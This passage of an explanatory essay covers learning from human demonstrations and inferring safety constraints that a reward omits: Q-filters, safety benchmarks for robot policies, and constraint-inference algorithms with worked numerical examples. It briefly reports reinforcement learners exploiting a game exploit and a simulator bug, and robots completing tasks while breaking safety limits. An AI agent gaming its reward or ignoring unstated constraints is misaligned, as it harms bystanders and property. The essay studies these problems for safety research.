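| Demonstrations and reward | 50,200 |
| Reward only | 51,688 |

The learner with demonstrations probably used the exploit, since it scored two and a half times as much as the person's best game and almost the same as the learner without demonstrations. Hester and colleagues do not say outright that it did. The demonstrations put it ahead for the first 36 million steps, after which the two learners performed alike.

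This learner had no Q-filter. Its cloning loss stayed on for the demonstrated steps throughout training:

J_E = max_a [ Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a) ] − Q(s,a_E)

Here a_E is the person's action, and l is a margin of 0.8 for every other action and 0 for a_E. The loss reaches zero only when the critic rates the person's action at least 0.8 above every alternative. Even this permanent cloning loss did not hold the learner to human scores, probably for two reasons. First, the loss applies only in states the person visited, so only the reward guides the learner elsewhere. Second, the margin is small. The method converts a reward of r points to log(1 + r), so 100 points become 4.6, which is more than five times the margin.

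Whether the exploit did any harm depends on what one wants from Road Runner, and cannot be judged from the score alone. For somebody who wants a high score, the exploit is a success, and Hester and colleagues count Road Runner among the 14 games in which their learner beat the best demonstration.

*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) has examples of both kinds of success. Its R2D3 agents learned from human demonstrations and beat the human baseline in four of eight simulated tasks. One task was to knock a ball off a plinth with a stick. People found it hard because their controls made it awkward to rotate a held object, and the agent did the same thing more efficiently. In another task, the agent found and exploited a bug in the simulation, which none of the demonstrations did. A Q-filter would drop the human action in both tasks.

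### Robots that succeed unsafely

Researchers usually judge a robot manipulation policy by whether it completed the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) revisits such tests to check how the robots behaved along the way. It evaluates vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. It leaves the tasks and the definition of success unchanged and adds eight kinds of safety check, such as limits on contact force, on tilting a held object and on pushing things that are not part of the task.

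Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of their attempts at a set of simulated tabletop tasks, but between 18% and 28% of their episodes broke at least one safety rule. In simulated kitchens, between 38% and 56% of the successful episodes broke at least one. One policy's success rate was almost 25 percentage points higher than another's, but 72.0% of its episodes were free of violations, compared with 77.4% of the other policy's.

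Some of the limits are strict. Moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation, and many people would do that in their own kitchens. Fan and colleagues therefore also measure how far each violation exceeds the limit. For contact force, their scale runs from 0 at the limit of 200 newtons to 1 at 400 newtons. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and a blow of 500 newtons scores 1, although each would add one violation to a simple count. An experiment on overrides would need a similar measure.

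These percentages show that a reward for success alone would leave out a good deal. They describe finished policies, so they cannot show how careful any demonstrators were or whether training on a reward removed that care. When Fan and colleagues trained one policy further, using the safety results to mark which behaviour to prefer, its share of safe episodes on one group of tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%.

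### The missing test

None of these experiments ran a Q-filter on safe demonstrations and measured the harm that the reward function omitted, and no published study appears to have done so. The comparisons between people and reward maximisers show that careful behaviour can score badly and that higher-scoring behaviour can be harmful. It is still an inference that a learner with a Q-filter would move from the careful behaviour to the higher-scoring one.

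Existing work on the filter hasn't tested whether it leads to more accidents when the reward omits a safety constraint. Nair and colleagues recorded only success and reward. Kim and colleagues write that the filter made learning safer, but their reward already penalised force. They also note that the filter's on-off switching tends to make the training updates oscillate, which can keep the policy from settling. An experiment that found more accidents with the filter would have to rule out this instability as the cause.

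Some evidence suggests that caution can survive a bad reward under other conditions. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on fixed recordings, without further practice. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward as fast as possible without falling. They replaced the correct reward with zero everywhere, with random numbers, or with the negative of the correct reward. The resulting policies often did much better than a behaviour clone, and they kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the three rewards gave credit for staying up.

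This happens because these algorithms penalise actions that lead outside the recorded data. In a small grid world, Li and colleagues ended a recording whenever the agent touched lava and let the others continue. The penalty then favoured the longer, safe recordings, and the agent reached its goal with any of the wrong rewards. A learner with a Q-filter normally has no such penalty, and it explores. Li and colleagues also warn that more varied data can make the kind of learner they studied more sensitive to errors in the reward.

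Most of what is needed for the missing test already exists. Papadopoulos and Vouros have published their human demonstrations with the cost and reward of every step. A researcher could train two learners on the same reward, one that clones every demonstrated action and one that uses the Q-filter, and log the cost without giving it to either learner. The program could also record whether the filter was on at each demonstrated state.

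The learner that clones everything is an essential comparison, because imitation is imperfect too. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained one learner that was rewarded only for behavior that a classifier could not tell apart from the person's. In Goal, its average cost was still 44.80, not far below SAC's 49.15, though its results varied widely between seeds. If a filtered learner had a similar cost, poor copying could explain all of it.

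The four tasks also allow a more specific prediction than a rise in accidents. In Goal, the filter should switch off for more of the person's actions as the learner's reward passes 11, and the cost should rise above that of the learner that clones everything. In Push, where the person still earns more reward than the learner, the filter should stay on for many of the demonstrated actions, and the two learners should differ much less. If the cost in Goal did not rise as the filter switched off, something other than the cloning loss would have to be keeping it down.

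## Reading a costly detour as evidence of a constraint

A Q-filter treats a demonstrated route as a mistake when it scores lower than the learner's own. Constraint inference instead treats the lower score as possible evidence of a constraint missing from the reward, because a competent person who passes up a better-scoring route probably has a reason.

Anwar and colleagues use their two bridges to illustrate this inference. The expert takes the longer bridge and scores poorly under the simulator's reward. If a learner assumes the expert had a good reason, it can infer that the short bridge is off limits without identifying that reason. The inference requires only the reward function and a demonstration in which the expert gives up some reward, so the simulator doesn't need to include the lion.

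Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove that the inference from detour to constraint is valid for an expert who always takes the best course the constraint permits. At any moment in the demonstration, the expert's next few actions can be replaced with others. The replacement's score is the reward it collects plus the most that anyone could still collect from there without breaking the constraint. If this score is higher than the expert's total from the same moment, the replacement must break the constraint. Otherwise, the replacement and its best permitted continuation would form a better permitted route than the expert's, which was already the best.

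At the fork in the earlier example, the shortcut over the rug was worth 6 and the demonstrated detour 3. If the demonstrator was a perfect optimiser, this difference proves that the shortcut breaks a constraint, but not which of its four steps is forbidden. People are not perfect optimisers. Zhang and colleagues do not expect their assumptions to hold exactly, and their algorithm uses the result as a rule of thumb.

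### How much a detour proves

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for imperfect demonstrators with a maximum-entropy model, which Anwar and colleagues also use. It gives each trajectory τ, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, the probability

P(τ) = exp(β·R~(τ)) / Z if τ breaks no constraint, and 0 otherwise

R~(τ) is the trajectory's total specified reward. Z is the sum of exp(β·R~) over all permitted trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how competent the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks a permitted trajectory at random, and as β grows the demonstrator comes closer to always picking the best one.

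Suppose the demonstrator has only the two routes and β is 1. If no constraint applies, the probability of the detour is e³/(e³ + e⁶), or 0.047. If a constraint rules out the rug, the detour is the only route left, so its probability is 1. One detour is therefore about 21 times as likely with the constraint as without it. Three independent detours favour the constraint by 21.1³, or about 9,400 to 1.

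With β = 0.1, the detour has a probability of 0.43 even when both routes are open, so three detours are only 13 times as likely with the constraint as without it.

Most things in a house are not off limits, so the constraint should also start with a low probability. The table uses a prior of 1 in 1,000.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the demonstrator takes the better of two open routes | 95% | 57% |
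| Evidence from three detours | 9,400 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| Odds of a constraint after three detours | 9 to 1 | 0.013 to 1 |
| Detours needed to make a constraint more likely than not | 3 | 9 |

The two columns differ only in how competent the learner assumes the demonstrator to be, yet the same three detours make the constraint about 90% likely in one and 1.3% likely in the other.

That assumption is easy to make by accident. Scobee and Sastry leave β out of their later formulas because they take the scale of the reward to account for it already. But designers usually choose the scale for convenience. If a designer subtracts 10 points per step instead of 1, and also multiplies the reward for arriving by 10, the best policy stays the same. The two routes now differ by 30 points, though, and at β = 1 a single detour favours a constraint by about ten trillion to 1.

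Something similar would happen with the human driving that Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded. In their Goal task, a gap of about 16 points separated the reward-trained learner from the person. At β = 1, that gap would make a run like the learner's about nine million times as likely as one like the person's, so a constraint would seem nearly certain. But the person improved with practice, so clumsy steering explains at least some of the gap.

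It is safer to set β by watching the demonstrator make choices where nobody suspects a constraint. Someone who takes the better of two open routes 95 times in 100, when the routes differ by 3 points, has a β of about 1 on that scale. This figure applies to choosing routes, and the same person may be far less reliable at controlling a gripper.

### Choosing the constraint that explains most

A detour around a rug also avoids the lamp beside it and the draught from the door, and the demonstrator may have wanted to avoid any of the three. Scobee and Sastry choose the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They start from a deliberately permissive model of the task. For example, a general model of driving might include speeds of up to 500 km/h, even though the road has a limit of 100 km/h. Each candidate constraint forbids one state, one action or one feature, such as a floor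 colour.

For each candidate constraint, the program calculates what share of trajectories would violate it at least once if the demonstrator were unconstrained. It discards any candidate that a demonstration violates, adds the remaining candidate with the largest share to its list of constraints, and repeats the calculation with that constraint in place.

Picking the largest share is the same as maximising the likelihood. When a constraint rules out none of the demonstrations, their values of exp(β·R~) stay the same and only Z changes. At the fork, ruling out the rug reduces Z from 423.5 to 20.1, a factor of 21, which matches the evidence from one detour in the calculation above. If unconstrained demonstrators would rarely have violated a candidate constraint, adding it barely changes Z, so demonstrations that comply with it are only weak evidence for it.

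If the program could forbid any combination of states and actions, it would fit the demonstrations best by forbidding everything the demonstrators did not do. The learner would then just copy them. Adding constraints one at a time avoids this if the program stops early enough. It stops when the next constraint would improve the match between predicted and observed trajectories by less than a chosen threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* restates the goal with an explicit penalty on the number of constraints, which has a similar effect.

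The 2024 survey's version has an adjustable weight that sets how much the fit must improve to justify adding another constraint. Choosing constraints greedily can miss the best set, because the best single constraint may not belong to the best pair. Scobee and Sastry prove that their greedy list always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best list of the same length.

The first test of the method used a simulated 9 by 9 grid, where an agent had to cross from the bottom left corner to the bottom right by a short path. From 100 demonstrations, the program correctly identified a forbidden colour, a forbidden action and forbidden cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations gave little evidence of a ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold,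 the program matched the observed paths closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist.

In the other experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had first recorded people crossing the same space without the obstacle and fitted the reward to those walks. This also calibrated the model to how directly people walk, so the researchers did not have to assume a value for β. The program found the obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also marked three cells as forbidden that were not part of the obstacle.

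The program learns a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one careless demonstrator can prevent it from learning that constraint. If eight of ten people go around the rug and two walk across it, the program won't learn to avoid the rug.

### Telling caution from incompetence

The calculation at the fork compares only two explanations for the longer route, a constraint and random error. People also take longer routes for other reasons, and a robot should copy only some of those routes.

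| Why the person went around the rug | What would point to this explanation | Should the robot do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Error: missed the turning | The person takes the shortcut next time | No |
| Limited skill or awkward controls | The detour stops with practice or better controls | No |
| Habit | Other people take the shortcut | No |
| Private information: a floorboard under the rug is loose | The detour stops once somebody repairs the board | Yes, until then |
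| A different goal: the view from the window | The person passes the window even where there is no rug | Usually not |
| A constraint: the rug has to stay clean | People avoid rugs in other rooms and on other errands | Yes |

Only the demonstrator knows about the lion on the bridge. Under the model of Anwar and colleagues, the learner would record the bridge as forbidden. This works well while the lion is there, but the learner would still avoid the bridge after the lion left.

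If a detour recurs across demonstrations, that is good evidence that it isn't a mistake. *Shades of Success* (2026) describes a family of robotics methods that rely on repetition, because demonstrations of the same task differ in their details but share whatever matters for the task. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) reports a related result for a robot that estimates what its partner is physically unable to do. In a simulation with two arms on mobile bases, the error of the estimate fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight.

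Repetition does not rule out habit, though. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a given person always goes around the rug out of habit, and that β is otherwise 1. Three detours by this person then favour a constraint by only 99 to 1, which raises the odds of a constraint from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.1 to 1. Further repetitions hardly help, because they are as likely under habit as under a constraint. Three detours, one each by three different people, favour a constraint by about 5,400 to 1 and bring the odds to about 5 to 1, as long as the three did not pick up the habit from each other.

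Agreement among demonstrators is most informative when they want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) simulated one traveller who liked grass and another who liked rocks, on a grid where neither could enter water. The program received ten unlabelled paths from each traveller, grouped them by apparent preference, estimated each group's preference, and looked for cells whose exclusion made all the paths together more likely. A method that assumes a single known reward could wrongly infer from the grass-lover's detours that ordinary ground was forbidden.

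On a 5 by 5 grid, Shah and colleagues' program inferred the constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Sorting travellers by taste seems to explain little of this improvement. The error was 0.0267 when the program assumed one kind of traveller and 0.0233 when it assumed two, and both figures varied by more than 0.03 between runs. Both versions estimated the travellers' tastes from their paths, while the two older methods took the reward as given, and that difference may matter more.

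The program also marked some dry cells as forbidden because neither traveller had gone there. People may all avoid a place simply because none of them has a reason to go there.

Choices that sacrifice reward are stronger evidence of a constraint when they cluster around one feature. Suppose five rooms each contain a fork like the one above, and in each room a demonstrator goes around the rug. At β = 1, a single constraint on rugs explains all five detours and gains a factor of 21 from each, or about 4 million to 1 in total. Five unrelated bans, one per room, would fit equally well, but each would need its own 1 in 1,000 coincidence. A clumsy demonstrator would have no reason to avoid rugs in particular. Papadopoulos and Vouros's recordings would allow a similar check. Caution is the better explanation if the person lost most of the 16 points near hazards, and the keyboard is the better explanation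 if the losses were spread evenly over the course.

Someone who avoids the rug when carrying a box, pushing a trolley and fetching the post is probably obeying a constraint rather than pursuing a personal goal, because the detour persists across tasks. If the existing demonstrations don't settle the question, the learner can request a more useful one. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that chooses start and goal positions for which the demonstrator's route would reduce uncertainty about the constraint. The learner could also ask the person why they took the detour.

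### Options the demonstrator never had

A detour is evidence of a constraint only if the demonstrator could have taken the shortcut. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies competent people whose controls prevent them from doing better. One group of demonstrations came from a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. A policy trained to copy these demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object. The paper's own method learns how much progress each state represents and lets the robot find faster ways to make that progress. It took 12 seconds, so the robot was right to depart from the demonstrations in this case.

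Another of their tests shows how little demonstrations may reveal. The demonstrators could move only up, down, left and right on a grid, so they followed the top row and then the right-hand column to the goal. The robot, which could also move diagonally, learned to cut across the middle. If a rug had covered the middle of the grid, careful demonstrators would have taken the same paths, and the robot would have had no basis in its data for avoiding the rug.

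Li and colleagues also limited some simulated demonstrators to 5% of the robot's full range of movement, to imitate people who demonstrate slowly for safety and reliability. They treat this slowness as a limitation the robot should overcome. That is reasonable if the slowness was meant to protect an inexperienced operator, but if it was meant to protect people nearby, the robot needs the same limit.

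*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) analyses what happens when a robot misjudges which options a person had. In the paper's example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. If a robot assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

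The robot can make the same mistake at the fork, in either direction. If the controls made the shortcut impossible, the person would go around with or without a constraint, so three detours would not be evidence of one. A robot that wrongly believes the shortcut was available, and assumes β = 1, calculates odds of 9 to 1 for a constraint that does not exist. If the shortcut was available but the robot believes it wasn't, the robot learns nothing from a person who went around to protect the rug.

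Even a 1% chance that the joystick ruled out the shortcut limits the evidence for a constraint to 100 to 1, however many people used that joystick. Other people's choices could settle whether the detour was one person's habit, but they can't rule out a limitation of the joystick, because every operator shares it. One demonstration with different controls would be more informative than a hundred with the same ones.

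Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch between the person's real options and those the robot assumed. They measured regret, the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. Regret was highest when the best option was unavailable to the person and each set contained options missing from the other, averaging 2.06 and reaching 24.7 in one case. It averaged 0.23 when the best option was still unavailable but the robot's assumed set included all the person's real options.

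What the robot infers depends on which options it thinks the person rejected. In one simulated case, the person could choose only between two long paths through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot did not know about the worse path and assumed that shorter paths with less lava were available. As far as it could tell, the person had picked the longest path with the most lava, so it concluded that the person wanted a long path and lava. If the robot had counted the rejected path among the options, it would have seen that the person preferred less lava.

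Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that the robot err towards assuming the person had many options, which makes it less likely to infer the opposite of what the person wants. For constraint inference, this also makes false constraints more likely, because the robot will conclude that a joystick operator refused many shortcuts that the joystick could not produce. The suggestion still seems sensible for a robot working around people and fragile things, since a false constraint usually just slows the robot down, while a missed one can lead it to break a vase.

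### Constraints that people sometimes break

Many real limits are not absolute. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, give the example of breaking the speed limit in an emergency. They replace each ban with a penalty that the learner subtracts from the known reward, the same form as R~ − C. Their program raises the penalty on any feature that occurs more often under its current policy than in the demonstrations, and lowers it on any feature that occurs less often.

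This accounts for both the eight people who went around the rug and the two who crossed it. If crossing carries a penalty c, the model puts the odds that a person goes around at exp(β(c − 3)) to 1. The observed odds are 4 to 1, so with β = 1 the best-fitting penalty is 3 + ln 4, or about 4.4. Crossing is then worth about 1.6 and going around is worth 3, so the robot goes around.

Assuming less competent demonstrators, with β = 0.1, raises the best-fitting penalty to about 16.9, because it takes a larger penalty to make such erratic people avoid the rug so consistently. It also makes the evidence that any penalty exists much weaker. At β = 1, the fitted penalty explains the ten choices about 300 million times better than no penalty does, but at β = 0.1 it explains them only 19 times better. A learner that reports only the size of the penalty would therefore report a larger penalty when it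 had less evidence for one.

Detours of different lengths give a better estimate of the penalty. If reliable demonstrators take three extra steps to avoid the rug but cross it when the detour would take ten, the penalty is between 3 and 10. If they always go around, however long the detour, the data give no upper limit on the penalty, and a ban fits just as well.

Glazier and colleagues tested their method on the same kind of grid as Scobee and Sastry. When the true constraints were absolute, it produced fewer false constraints than Scobee and Sastry's method from small numbers of demonstrations and about as many from large ones. In the tests with penalties, each violation lost 50 points and each straight move lost 4, so a detour of up to twelve extra straight moves lost fewer points than one violation. On a 9 by 9 grid, breaking a constraint on purpose was probably seldom the better choice.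 The demonstrations came from a computed optimal policy, so the experiments do not show how well the method captures the compromises people make.

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) converts each penalty into a probability that something is off limits, so that penalties can be compared with bans. The formula compares the penalty with σ, the typical spread of the rewards, and gives a probability of 0.5 when the two are equal. Even a penalty of zero gets a probability of 0.27, so the numbers are better for ranking suspected constraints than for deciding how likely each one is.

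A soft constraint can also be a budget. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "do not use more than 3 units of energy", applied to the average over all trips. Nine trips that use 2 units and one that uses 10 satisfy this rule because their average is 2.8. A learner that assumed the limit applied to each trip could not infer a limit below 10 from them.

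Gaurav and colleagues assume the reward is known because it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a person is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. They also expect that, if the demonstrations are suboptimal, their method will find constraints under which they are optimal. For example, if a driver takes every corner wide because the steering is stiff, the robot could learn a rule against tight turns.

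## Algorithms that learn the constraint and then optimise the reward

Scobee and Sastry's program tries candidate constraints one at a time. That works on a small grid, but a robot's joints can take any angle, so there are too many candidates to list. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network to recognise forbidden states and actions. Their method, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, also trains a policy to maximise the specified reward within those limits. The policy can improve on a demonstrator's fumbles, as a learner with a Q-filter does, and still stay off the rug.

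### A loop between policy and constraint

The network, ζ, takes a state and an action and produces a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted and 0 means forbidden. The value ζ(τ) of a whole trajectory is the product of the values of its steps, so a single forbidden step rules it out. Training runs in a loop:

1. The program trains a policy on the specified reward, with a bonus for varied behaviour, while holding its expected cost, 1 − ζ, below a very small budget.
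2. It runs this policy in a simulator and records the trajectories.
3. It compares them with the expert's trajectories and lowers ζ for steps that only the learner takes.
4. It starts again with the new ζ.

Each adjustment makes the demonstrations more probable under the maximum-entropy model that Scobee and Sastry use. For N expert trajectories τ_i and M learner trajectories τ̂_j, the gradient is approximately

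∇L = (1/N) Σ_i ∇log ζ(τ_i) − (1/M) Σ_j ∇log ζ(τ̂_j)

The first sum raises ζ along the expert's trajectories, and the second lowers it along the learner's. The sums cancel where both go equally often. At the fork, with β = 1, an unconstrained learner crosses the rug 95% of the time and the expert never does, so ζ falls for the rug. In this model, the learner crosses 17% of the time once the shortcut's ζ falls to 0.01, and 2% at 0.001, where the two sums nearly balance.

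Training a new policy for every adjustment to ζ would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse each batch of trajectories for several adjustments. They reweight the batch as ζ changes and stop reusing it when it no longer represents what the policy would do.

With limited data, the network can also overfit and forbid too much. To discourage this, the researchers add a penalty to the objective:

−δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|

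The sum covers both the expert's and the learner's trajectories, and δ is a fixed number from 0 up to 1. The penalty applies to any value of ζ below 1, so forbidding a step improves the objective only if it makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable. Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold has the same purpose. Neither the gradient nor the penalty directly affects places that both the expert and the learner avoid, so what the network forbids there depends on how it generalises.

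In simulation, the method performed as well as the expert. It stopped the learner from shuttling back and forth on the lap track and kept two walking robots out of a forbidden zone behind the starting point. A learner trained only on the reward tended to enter that zone because these robots could walk backwards more easily than forwards.

### Moving the constraint to another body

A constraint that belongs to the environment should hold for any robot that works there. Anwar and colleagues tested this by applying the constraint they had learned from the four-legged Ant robot to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple Point robot. The Point robot earned reward for driving in a circle that passed through the forbidden zone. For this robot, they trained the constraint network on the Ant's position alone, because the rest of the Ant's state describes a body that the Point robot does not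 have.

The experiments compared the method with two baselines. One was a plain classifier trained to distinguish the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained learner. The other adapted a well-known imitation method that trains a network to distinguish the expert from the current learner, and used that network as the constraint. This imitation baseline matched the main method on the original Ant task.

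On the new robots, neither baseline entered the forbidden zone, but both earned less than an agent trained without any constraint, which itself did badly because the test ended an episode at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines ruled out too many states and actions. Only the constraint learned by their own method let the new robots earn as much as an expert.

If violations were the only measure, all three methods would have scored perfectly or nearly so, as would a robot that never moves. The experiment does not isolate the cause of the difference, but the penalty on needless constraints is a plausible explanation, since the plain classifier has nothing like it.

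### Why one task is not enough

Even with such a penalty, many constraints fit the demonstrations of a single task, including a ban on everything not demonstrated. Kim and colleagues attribute the tendency to learn such a ban to the bonus for varied behaviour, which makes the learner sometimes visit every state it can reach, whereas the expert visits only a few.

Suppose all the demonstrations at the fork are trips from the door to the kitchen. A ban on the rug explains them, and so does a ban on everything in the room except the detour. Both constraints produce the same trips to the kitchen, but a robot sent to the window could not get there under the wider ban.

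Kim and colleagues use demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards and share one constraint. They set up a game between a constraint c and one policy π_k for each task k:

- The constraint maximises Σ_k [ J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^E, c) ].
- Each policy maximises J(π_k, r_k) subject to J(π_k, c) ≤ 0.

Here J(π, f) is the expected total of f over an episode, r_k is the known reward for task k, and π_k^E is the expert's policy for that task. A constraint scores higher when it assigns cost to things that learners do and experts do not, summed over all the tasks. Forbidding the floor by the window would now assign cost to the expert who went there, so the wider ban no longer fits the demonstrations.

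For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that at least one constraint found during the game leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. Over an episode of T steps, that policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T. Here ε̄ is how much worse the chosen constraints were, on average, than the best single constraint in hindsight, and it shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The expert has to be safe but need not be efficient. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, their learner earned more than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

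A second theorem covers new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. With enough training tasks, the learner will on average be nearly as safe as an expert and earn nearly as much reward, though it may still do badly on an unusual task. The number of training tasks required grows with the square of the episode length, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

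Identifying the constraint exactly would take much more data. In general, it requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and a 9 by 9 grid with eight possible moves has 648 of them. Kim and colleagues consider this goal unnecessarily strict, because a robot only needs to learn the constraint in the places its tasks might take it.

They tested the method in a maze whose walls the Ant could walk through, with a penalty for doing so. In each of ten tasks, the Ant had to get from the left side to a different goal on the right. A constraint learned from one task included walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking their maximum, also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together recovered most of the real walls, and the policies matched the experts'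 reward and safety after the first round.

### Mixtures of safe demonstrators

Kim and colleagues' method needs the reward for every demonstration, but people rarely state theirs. Two drivers may obey the same traffic rules while one hurries and the other prefers a smooth ride. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) learn the constraints without knowing these rewards. They assume only that every demonstrator obeyed the constraints, and that each constraint limits a weighted sum of measurable features, such as time spent speeding or time spent close to another car.

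Suppose one driver averages 4 seconds above the speed limit and 0 seconds too close to other cars, while another averages 0 seconds speeding and 2 seconds too close. A policy that averages 2 seconds speeding and 1 second too close is halfway between them. If the cost is any weighted sum of these two times, the policy's cost is the average of the drivers' costs, so the policy is within the budget if both drivers are.

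The same argument works for any number of demonstrators. The safe set consists of all policies whose average features are a mixture of the demonstrators' features:

f(π) = Σ_i w_i f(π_i), with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = 1

The program finds the boundaries of this set and maximises a new reward within them. Every policy in the set is safe when the program has the demonstrators' exact average features. When it estimates those averages from recorded trips, the policies are safe up to a small error that shrinks with more recordings. Lindner and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set is certain to be safe. For any policy outside the set, there are some rewards and limits under which all the demonstrators behaved optimally and that policy breaks a limit.

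The guarantee depends on every demonstrator being safe. If two out of ten people always walk across the rug and the program treats them as safe, the set includes a policy that always crosses it.

Kim and colleagues object that the method forces the learner to replay earlier behaviour, so it might do very badly on a new task. This is largely true when the features are a full record of which states and actions a policy visits. In 10 by 10 grids, Lindner and colleagues found that their method did no better than storing the demonstrators' policies and picking the best one if the environment stayed the same. When they trained in a grid where 20% of moves were random and tested in one without randomness, the stored policies became unsafe but the convex safe set remained safe.

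Coarser features leave the learner more freedom. In a driving simulator, the program learned from demonstrations of only left and right turns at an intersection and was then rewarded for going straight. With about 200 demonstrations, it drove safely and earned a high reward. It also stayed safe when aggressive traffic replaced the cautious surrounding traffic. Some of this safety came from a fallback: when the program found no policy inside the safe set, the car stopped in front of the intersection and earned nothing.

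### Why a fitted penalty may not carry over

Lindner and colleagues also tested methods that express the limits as a penalty on the reward. One of them was given the demonstrators' rewards and only had to fit a shared penalty. These methods usually avoided crashes, which the reward already penalised, but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely. Violations became much more frequent when the task changed, probably because the penalty was then the wrong size.

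The rug example shows how this can happen. Suppose the household lets the robot cross the rug on at most half of its trips. On one errand, crossing saves 3 points, so the best permitted policy crosses on exactly half of the trips. The robot would always cross if the penalty for crossing were below 3, and never cross if it were above 3. A penalty of exactly 3 makes crossing and going around equally good, so crossing on half of the trips is optimal, but so is crossing on all of them.

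On a second errand, crossing saves 6 points, and only a penalty of 6 makes the permitted policy optimal. No single penalty works for both errands, although the rule is the same. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the rewards are known.

A learner that stores the rule as a budget avoids this problem. Training adjusts the weight λ on the cost to fit the budget, so λ settles around 3 on the first errand and 6 on the second. Kim and colleagues' method also rescales the cost for each task, so, as they point out, the impossibility result does not apply to it.

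On any ordinary errand, a large enough penalty has the same effect as an outright ban, but demonstrations rarely reveal how large it has to be. The eight people who went around the rug and the two who crossed it gave a best-fitting penalty of about 4.4 points. On a new errand with a ten-step detour, a robot with that penalty crosses the rug, while a robot with a ban goes around. The ban is better if the rug must stay clean however long the detour. But if the right penalty for dirtying the rug is 5 points, the robot should cross, and the ban wastes five points' worth of time.

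*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a learner can include safety in the reward it learns, but needs explicit constraints to transfer that reward efficiently to new tasks. However, safety is simpler to learn as a penalty in the reward. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, cite earlier work showing that for some kinds of constraint, learning from a single task reduces to ordinary reward inference. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a trade-off between simpler inference and better generalisation.

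### Treating better-scoring behaviour as suspect

In Anwar and colleagues' loop, the learner has to cross the rug repeatedly before the network learns to forbid crossing. These violations are harmless in a simulator but not in a house. Zhang and colleagues avoid them with a method called counterfactual KKT, which uses only hypothetical violations.

The KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions describe what the best permitted choice looks like. Let g(x) ≤ 0 mean that x is permitted. Leaving out the terms for the robot's dynamics, the conditions are

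g(x) ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0, λ·g(x) = 0, and ∇[ −r(x) + λ·g(x) ] = 0

If the choice is inside the permitted region, λ is 0 and no small change would increase the reward. On the boundary, the reward may still increase in the forbidden direction, and λ measures how fast it would increase if the constraint were relaxed.

Suppose a robot earns 2 points more for every metre closer it passes to a bystander, and the demonstrator always passes at exactly 1 metre. Passing at 90 centimetres would earn more, so the demonstrator's choice is not optimal unless there is a constraint. If the distance must be at least 1 metre, all the conditions hold with λ = 2. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, search for the constraints under which the demonstrations come closest to meeting these conditions.

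Demonstrations never enter the forbidden region, so the conditions provide little information about what lies beyond its boundary. Zhang and colleagues add this information in four steps:

1. They train a model on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. They take stretches of 24 demonstrated steps, add random changes to the actions, and use the model to predict where the changed actions would lead.
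3. They compare the predicted return with that of the expert's own actions. Both include an estimate of the reward still to come after the 24 steps.
4. If the changed actions would earn more, they train the constraint network to treat that stretch as forbidden.

A Q-filter makes nearly the same comparison as counterfactual KKT but uses the result in the opposite way. At the fork, the shortcut scores 3 points more than the detour. This counts against the detour in a Q-filter but against the shortcut in counterfactual KKT, so accurate value estimates help counterfactual KKT protect the rug.

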